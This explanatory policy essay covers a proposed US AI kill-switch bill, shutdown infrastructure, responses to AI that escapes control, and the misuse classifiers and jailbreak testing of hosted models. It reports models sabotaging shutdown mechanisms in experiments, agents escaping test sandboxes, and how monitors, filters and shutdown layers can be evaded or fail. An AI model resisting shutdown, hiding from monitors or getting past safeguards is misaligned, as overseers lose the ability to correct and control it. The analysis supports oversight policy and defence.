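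The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and a request that gets no answer in that time counts as refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court, so a company that wins may already have lost weeks of business.

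Fines run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day, either fine would be ruinous. But a company that earns more than about $7.3 billion a year from its model, or $20 million a day, would lose more by shutting it down than by paying even the higher fine. The Attorney General could also seek a court order, which would be much more dangerous to ignore.

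### What counts as an incident

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident, all of which must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
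- a "loss-of-control scenario".

In a loss-of-control scenario, the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing its safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

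Only unintended conduct has to reach a minimum level of harm to count as a covered incident, so an agent that rewrote its own permissions to finish a routine chore could cause one without hurting anyone. The response would have to be proportionate, so officials would have no grounds for a full shutdown, but the company would have to report the episode within 15 days. A company running millions of agents could have to file a great many reports. The definition of a covered incident is much broader than the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk.

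The bill covers malicious use less clearly. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the model pursued a goal that its users intended but its developer did not. The bill mentions operators and users separately but defines neither, so lawyers could argue over whether the spies counted as operators. The bill would have required Anthropic to be able to suspend their accounts, but the Secretary probably could not have issued an emergency order.

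Ted Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress takes over in January. In August he told CNBC that advanced closed-weight models "are already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

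In September, John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass a separate Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, citing risks and the need to understand the subject better (Bolt's *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (2026)). The Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way.

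### The cases behind the bill

Lieu's office says the Act addresses the problems caused by two recent incidents: the break-in at Hugging Face and the Commerce Department's temporary block on two Anthropic models. The Act's text does not clearly cover either one.

The break-in began in a structured test. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, the agent combined a GPT model with one that OpenAI had not yet released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so government lawyers could argue that the test ended when the models left their sandbox. OpenAI could reply that the bill's exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

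Legislators have a good reason to exclude tests from incident reporting. Testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and a developer that had to report every instance to the government would have an incentive to test less. But the exclusion should end when the system affects someone outside the test. CISA could not make that change by rule, because it would have power to revise the definitions of covered companies and systems but not of covered incidents.

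The requirement that a company offer its system to third parties leaves another gap. A developer could use a very capable model only for its own research without having to be able to shut it down. The requirement can also be read more broadly, so that once a company qualifies because of one product, the duty covers every model it owns above the $100 million threshold, including unreleased ones. Congress could add a sentence to clarify which reading applies.

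In the Anthropic case, Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which then identified software vulnerabilities and demonstrated how to exploit them. Nobody reported deaths, major damage or a model resisting shutdown. The Secretary would have had to argue that Anthropic did not intend the model to have the goal of helping with exploits, and that the researchers' work was not structured testing.

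The duty to maintain a switch is also loose. The bill does not say how fast the switch must work or require anyone to test it before an emergency. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed during an attack could repair it three weeks later and owe nothing for the defect. CISA could set time limits and require drills in its rules. Refineries and chemical plants have long used automatic emergency shutdown systems, and they test them regularly to find defects before an emergency.

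### California's "full shutdown"

SB 1047, the California bill of 2024, would have imposed the duty much earlier, before training began. A developer of a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar power over customers who used their machines for such models. The duty did not depend on release or revenue, so it would have covered a test like OpenAI's.

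Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He warned in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object to the idea of a shutdown. In a statement the same day, he announced that he had signed a different bill, which required the state's emergency office to expand its work on AI threats to critical infrastructure (Governor of California, 2024).

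The federal bill also uses cost to decide which systems it covers, so Newsom's first objection applies to it too. The objection is weaker against a shutdown duty than against a general safety law, because a duty to shut down a small model would achieve less. A small model can run on many more machines, most of them outside its developer's control.

After the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order does not yet require a shutoff, but in it he asks experts to consider one alongside independent audits (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). He named those experts on 23 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*,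 2026).

### What happens when someone presses the switch

An ordinary program called the inference engine passes each request to the chips that hold the model's weights. The simplest way to stop the model is to make the engine refuse new requests. An agent that depends on the model then receives no new commands. The weights remain in storage, so investigators can study them and the company can restart the model later.

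Stopping inference does not undo what an agent has already done. If it has installed a program on another company's server, that program can keep running without the model, and any password it has sent to an outsider is still compromised. Somebody has to remove the program and change the password separately.

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how the system works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. When they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests inference, the engine checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does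 not. The delay can last up to 35 seconds because the engine briefly relies on a stored copy of earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

If Control Room breaks down, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests that depend on it, which engineers call failing closed. An agent that attacked Control Room to avoid a halt would therefore stop itself, along with every other job that relied on it. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services run on a separate architecture with their own shutdown procedures.

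Thirty-five seconds is short compared with the four days OpenAI's models went unchecked in July. If Control Room had existed then, it would have stopped them quickly once someone gave the order, but that would have helped little if nobody noticed the problem for four days. Faster shutdown mainly helps companies that already detect trouble quickly.

### When the switch is out of reach

A developer can stop a model only on machines it controls or whose owners will cooperate. If a thief copies the weights, or the developer publishes them, the developer cannot stop the other copies on its own. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes six increasingly drastic responses to a system that has escaped control and explains how each could fail.

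| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer or the company deploying the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other people's machines |
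| Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or cannot be reached, and a court order takes time |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | Officials miss one connection, or lack clear legal power |
| Cut the electricity | Utility or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent moves abroad |

The AI Kill Switch Act would mostly strengthen the response in the third row and the developer's part of the second. Its emergency orders go to covered AI companies, so they would not cover a data-centre owner or internet carrier that does not meet the definition. Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's power quickly. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The researchers also note that running a model takes far less computing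 power than training it, so many smaller and less visible sites could host an escaped copy. They say cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move to new machines faster than people can find it and issue an order.

Hardware could make copies of a model easier to stop. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with valid authorisation, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Whoever issued the authorisations could cut off a stolen copy without knowing who had stolen it. But this would not affect chips already in use, and it would give the issuer great power over everyone else's computing.

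The opposite problem arises when the switch works but people depend on the model. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages needs another way to sort them when the model stops. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, emphasises that broader shutdowns make this problem worse. An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and block one internet address or many. The briefing suggests choosing the least disruptive measure that will stop the incident, which requires knowing where it comes from and who controls the relevant switch. Some commercial products already let operators choose how much to shut down. Axios reports that one from Salesforce, a business-software company, can stop a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, by blocking the credentials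 the agent needs.

In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its hosted models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The episode confirmed that a company can withdraw a hosted frontier model from all its customers, and that an order aimed at some users can affect all of them if the company cannot tell them apart.

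### Whether a model can be built to accept shutdown

An outside switch works best if the model does not resist it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, gives conditions under which a rational agent would not disable its off switch. The agent has the same goal as the person, but is unsure whether the action it is considering is good or bad for that person. It can act at once, switch itself off (which has a value of 0), or defer by proposing the action and letting the person decide whether to stop it.

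Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the agent defers to a person who always judges correctly, that person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. The agent gains 2 by leaving the off switch in place, which equals the expected loss that the person prevents.

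Suppose the person still stops every bad action but also wrongly stops 30 per cent of good ones. Deferring is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3, less than the 7 from acting, so the agent prefers to bypass the person. More generally, let *p* be the probability that the action is good, *g* the gain if it is, *l* the loss if it is bad, and *e* the share of good actions that the person wrongly stops. Deferring is better than acting when *e* < (1 − *p*)*l* / (*pg*). In this example, the threshold is about 22 per cent.

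| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring to a judge who wrongly stops 30% | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 3.5 | None |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.3 | 22% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 6.93 | 2% |

The more certain an agent is about what a person values, the less human error it will tolerate before overriding that person. If its confidence is justified, overriding someone who makes mistakes serves them better on average, but it is dangerous if the agent is 99 per cent confident and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), by Ryan Carey, shows that an agent with mistaken beliefs about what people value may ignore a shutdown command for this reason.

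These assumptions fit trained models only loosely. In the game, the designers give the agent the person's own interests as its goal, along with an accurate sense of its uncertainty about them. Developers of language models reward answers and completed tasks that earn high grades, and hope that good intentions result. They cannot find a goal or a probability by inspecting the weights. The game also assumes that the person controlling the off switch is authorized to use it and understands the proposed action. Real supervisors may be tired or badly informed, and a thief might be giving the orders. The most useful practical lesson from the game is that an agent should be uncertain enough to ask. Developers can train and test for this, but the theorem does not establish that a trained model will do it.

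Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to being switched off. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and colleagues, examines this approach. The numbers above illustrate the difficulty. An agent that expects 7 from continuing and 0 from stopping has a reason to block the switch. If its designers credit it with 7 whenever someone shuts it down, it no longer has that reason, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. If they credit it with 8, it has a reason to provoke people into pressing the switch.

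Experiments show that training has not reliably made models accept shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when explicitly told not to interfere. In the worst case, a model did so in 97 per cent of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. That suggests the models were confused about their priorities rather than driven to survive. Palisade's later results weaken this explanation, because some models still resisted shutdown when the instructions were clear.

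A model that disables a shutdown script just to finish a chore is still a problem for a company that wants a reliable switch, because the behaviour matters more than the cause. These experiments used models from 2025, and their rates don't carry over to the models of late 2026, but they are a good reason to put the switch where the model cannot alter it. Control Room follows this principle, since the inference engine refuses the request regardless of how the model would respond.

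### Who decides, and what stops

The lawyers Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified.

The bill's clearest provision is that the Secretary of Homeland Security decides, acting through the director of CISA and after consulting two other officials. Critics can fairly object that a political appointee would decide whether an incident had occurred and would also be the first to review that decision. Lieu replies that the government needs "clear authority and process" to stop rogue models. The June episode supports his argument. Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on export regulations, which let it impose a licence requirement by letter with immediate effect.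 Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent standard for using it. The bill would at least require a specific finding, a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and would give the company an appeal.

It is less clear what an order would stop. A covered "system" includes software and tools that use AI to operate autonomously, and a covered company may be one that builds its product on another company's model. Such a company can turn off its own product but not the model behind it. An order to the model's developer could disable thousands of unrelated products. The sponsors' answer is the graduated response, which would be a good answer, but the bill does not require CISA to adopt one.

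Other critics think the switch is dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes that case in its title. An opinion piece in CyberScoop compares a mandatory switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to guarantee the government access. Within a year, researchers had found a serious flaw that let unauthorised people exploit that access. The CyberScoop piece concedes the analogy is limited, because the Clipper Chip exposed private messages and a kill switch would not. The bill also leaves the switch with the company and gives the government no direct access. Still, a hacker who took over the switch could shut down every service that relied on the model, so the company would have to protect the switch as carefully as the model's weights.

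Supporters answer that control makes wider use possible. In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall, head of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, compares the switch to the brakes that let people drive fast. Hosted services already need a way to stop a faulty model, so maintaining one should add only modest costs for companies of this size. The emergency power is harder to defend as drafted, because the bill would not repeal or limit the export powers behind June's shutdown. An administration that could not show a covered incident might still use those powers, without the bill's appeal or its report to Congress.

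## Refusals and filters against malicious use

A shutdown order cuts off every customer of a model at once. To stop one malicious customer and keep serving the rest, the developer of a hosted model has to judge each request. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests and runs filters to catch those the model fails to refuse. Experts now need hours instead of minutes to defeat the best of these safeguards. But the safeguards also block many people doing legitimate work, and determined attackers still get past them.

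### One request, five checks

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model for a program that breaks into a hospital's server. An input classifier, usually a smaller AI model, first scores how likely the request is to be harmful and blocks it if the score is above a threshold set by the operator. Anthropic runs such checks on every request to its Fable models. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. An input classifier will probably catch a blunt request to attack a hospital but may miss one that never mentions the hospital.

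If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it. To train refusals, a developer collects harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, and fine-tunes the model to decline the harmful requests and answer the others. The harmless examples matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. But training makes the right response more likely without guaranteeing it. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) points out that many models respond differently to the same input when they receive it twice.

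While the model answers, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. To build the simplest kind of activation classifier, a developer records the activations *h* for many harmful and harmless exchanges, then finds numbers *w* and *b* that make *w*·*h* + *b* high for the harmful ones and low for the rest. This check takes little extra computation because the model has already computed *h*. It can sometimes detect a harmful subject behind innocent wording, since the model has to work out what a request means to answer it, but it can fail on subjects unlike its training examples. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6.

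An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway. Its advantage is that it evaluates what the customer would receive, however strange the request. It cannot determine how the customer will use the answer, and the customer may have read the beginning before the classifier stops it.

The last check covers the whole account. Monitoring systems and staff review many conversations for patterns that no single request reveals, and can then restrict or ban the customer. OpenAI also has the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. This layer had the best chance against the 2025 espionage campaign, in which each task looked innocent by itself. However, it usually acts after the model has given some help, and it fails if the company cannot tell that several accounts belong to one group. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked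 misuse of its AI* reports that Anthropic had stopped attempts at cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, but such announcements can include only the misuse that the company found.

Monitoring requires keeping records, which reduces users' privacy. Fable 5 users must let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. Some independent testers withheld their confidential test questions for that reason, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

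### Why most flags are wrong

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It therefore catches 95 harmful requests, misses 5, and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of the requests it flags are harmful.

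In general, if a share *b* of requests is harmful, and the classifier catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are right is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Here *b* is one in 100,000, so the result depends almost entirely on *f*. Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, about 99 per cent of its flags would still be wrong. For half of them to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 105,000.

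A second classifier can help, but the operator has to decide how to combine the two. The table assumes that both are equally accurate and make mistakes independently.

| Rule for blocking | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Innocent requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 95 | 5 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both classifiers must agree | About 90 | About 10 | About 10 | 90% |
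| Either classifier is enough | Over 99 | Under 1 | About 20,000 | 0.5% |

In practice, classifiers often make mistakes on the same requests, so combining them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. The operator must still choose between missing more attackers and blocking more innocent customers.

The right choice depends on what happens after a request is flagged. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each flag, 10,000 flags would take more than 800 hours. Refusing flagged requests costs the company less but frustrates customers. If the company instead sends them to a weaker model, customers still get an answer, so the company can tolerate many more false flags.

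The calculation treats each harmful request as a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, 14 attempts give a better-than-even chance that at least one will. Banning an account after its third block would cut the attacker's chance to about 14 per cent. But a customer who sends 1,000 innocent requests a month would expect to be wrongly blocked once, and would have about an 8 per cent chance of being blocked three or more times, enough for a ban. In practice the risk would be much higher for security researchers and biologists, whose ordinary work resembles the requests the classifier is meant to block.

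### From Constitutional Classifiers to Fable 5

Anthropic has published more than most developers about how well its filters work. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, and had a model generate training examples from it. They used these to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. They then invited outsiders to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a range of forbidden requests. In more than 3,000 hours, none of the 183 participants found one that produced detailed answers to all ten test questions.

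That prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. The researchers tested a revised version on 10,000 machine-written attacks, of which 86 per cent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24 per cent. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public challenge that lasted only a few days. Four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The low success rate of the automated attacks was therefore a poor guide to what skilled people could do.

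Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that uses less computing power and reads the request and the answer together, which helps when an answer looks harmless by itself. A light check of the model's activations screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computing power. The system refused 0.05 per cent of real customer traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. On the 10 million requests in the example above, a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would mean 5,000 refusals, nearly all of them mistaken.

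Anthropic accepted that Fable 5's safeguards would wrongly block many more requests so that they would miss fewer attacks. The model came out on 9 June 2026. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, without its safeguards it has the same hacking ability as Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the public in April. Anthropic doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary therefore tends to reach only low-risk material.

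When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model usually answers instead. As of late 2026, this is Opus 5 for biology, chemistry and some kinds of AI development, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Fable blocks outright any attempt to extract its reasoning. The apps switch models automatically and notify the user, but businesses that use Anthropic's programming interface must set up the switch themselves. The notices matter because users objected at launch to one guardrail that Anthropic had disclosed deep in a 319-page safety document. Fortune (2026) reported that the backlash led Anthropic to be more open.

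Early results were good, though most come from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, by Bansal, reports that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for a bounty and found none, and that the model fell back to a weaker one less than 5 per cent of the time. But Amazon researchers found a bypass, which led to the model's suspension in June, three days after launch. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved the model shortly before its release, according to people close to the matter cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

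Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws, and every model the company tested could produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the bypass more than 99 per cent of the time. That figure does not measure how well Fable would resist a bypass nobody has reported yet. The company also admitted that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

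Fable 5's initial filter blocked almost everything in biology. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. This mostly helped people with everyday health questions, students and clinicians. Fable still passes requests about virology, toxicology and drug design to the weaker model, and Anthropic does not recommend it for professional biology research. The company says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, so outsiders cannot tell whether it now misses dangerous requests more often.

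### How long it takes to break a safeguard

Someone will probably defeat any given filter eventually, so testers often measure how much work that takes. The most recent comparable government figures are in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute's staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks that make a protected model answer about as accurately as a similar unprotected one. At the time of the report, they had found one in every system they had tested.

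The effort needed to defeat safeguards had risen sharply in the best cases. The institute compared two models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. Defeating the older model's safeguards took an expert 10 minutes with a weakness that was already public, while defeating the newer model's took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

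Much of this progress was limited to particular companies and subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, reports that defeating one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Companies had concentrated on biology, which is also easier to protect because fewer customers have an innocent reason to ask for the most dangerous details. The institute also found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

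More capable models are not necessarily more resistant to attack. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much time and money a company spends on its defences. This gives some support to legal duties, since a company can choose to spend more.

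In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. If software can find jailbreaks, the hours an expert needs to find one become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to break. Later that year, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including longer tasks in which the model acted as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

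OpenAI's later models do better on the company's own tests. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell almost fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 per cent, without counting the filters around the model. The figure probably overstates how well Astra would resist an attacker with new ideas, because OpenAI chose the tests and trained the model to resist this kind of attack.

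Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack, because a model may appear to comply but give a vague or wrong answer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used automated attacks to test three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful aims. It counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. A looser rule would have made the same models look weaker. Companies and attackers also disagree about what counts. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after Fable 5 came out, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak.

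To settle such arguments, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, however well it works otherwise. The Amazon bypass would score low if Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right. A government that used the scale would therefore need to check the company's claims about what other models can do.

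### Anthropic's pause on new releases

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which Dario Amodei said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). CyberScoop reports a six-week delay to the company's latest model, which Amodei said could last longer if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as making sure safety measures keep up with the pace of development.

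As a model becomes more capable, its filter has to catch a larger share of harmful requests to keep the risk the same. Missing five harmful requests in a hundred may be tolerable when the model's answers offer little that an attacker could not find elsewhere. If a new model's answers are ten times as useful to an attacker, those five misses could do ten times the damage. To return to the earlier level of risk, the filter would have to miss no more than one harmful request in 200.

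The pause is costly, and it is the kind of restraint that developers promised in Seoul in 2024. But Anthropic has not published the standard its classifiers must meet, so the public will not be able to tell whether the company met it before ending the pause. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, who now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, may be able to tell. California's law would require a pause like this only if the company's own framework had promised one.

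### When attackers and defenders need the same answer

Many requests are dual-use, meaning the answer could serve a harmful or a legitimate purpose. A hospital's security team needs to know about a flaw in its server software to fix it, and someone trying to steal the hospital's data needs the same information. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable's classifiers should do |
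|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
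| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic says it judges high-risk work by who is doing it and with what authorisation. The text of a request often contains neither, and an attacker can lie about both. If 999 defenders and one attacker send an identical request, a classifier that sees only the text has to either block them all or allow them all. A more accurate classifier would not help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the attacker from the defenders. There are also theorems about what filters can never catch, but this problem would arise even if a filter interpreted every request perfectly.

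Biology has similar cases. Researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom toxins that make human blood pressure crash. Anthropic is concerned that a sophisticated attacker can present dangerous work as this kind of research, and that a reviewer who sees only one exchange may be unable to tell the difference.

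Developers have responded by checking the customer as well as the request. Anthropic gives Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable, to selected organisations that use it for defence. Anthropic also has verification programmes for security and life-science professionals. OpenAI restricts Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, first to a group of testers and then to defenders in its Daybreak Blue programme. Such checks let a hospital's security team, for example, use abilities that would be too risky to offer everyone. But they require companies to collect evidence that a small firm or a researcher in a poor country may struggle to provide, and they give attackers a reason to steal verified accounts.

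### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model because harm depends on context. They also argue that no amount of testing can establish that a model itself is safe, and they compare trying to build a model nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer nobody can use for bad things. They think red-teaming should mainly give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They would judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do without it.

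Anthropic's severity scale is now based on much the same reasoning. The company gives the example of a model jailbroken to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before then, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would score zero. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model also relies on marginal risk, because the company is betting that the weaker model's answer adds little to what the customer could get elsewhere.

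Amodei puts more weight on the developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that developers largely determine how easily attackers can misuse their models, through the safeguards they choose and the testing they do. This is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position than it sounds, because a company that monitors accounts and verifies customers on its hosted service is already using some of the context they consider decisive. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing for persuasive emails and ordinary code, since the harm depends on how people use them. It is less convincing for detailed help with a pandemic pathogen, because few people have a legitimate need for that and a later defence, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, might come too late or fail.

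Rescorla thinks it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users" and that guardrails on hosted models are only "modestly effective". Developers and attackers keep finding ways around each other's latest work, and he does not expect developers to win soon, if ever. Even if they did, an attacker could switch to an open-weight model, whose safeguards are easy to remove. He concludes that governments should focus on limiting the damage from misuse. Casper and Mindermann (2026), with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, reached a similar view in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They say that attackers can consistently get around the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities, and that prevention alone is not enough.

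The best reply is that a safeguard can be worth having even if experts can defeat it. Most people who might misuse a model are not experts, and many will give up if the attempt takes days or gets their account banned. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, partly to make coordinated attacks more expensive. Rescorla's own account partly supports this reply, since he says that attackers who turn to open-weight models must supply their own computers and accept slightly worse results than the most advanced models give.

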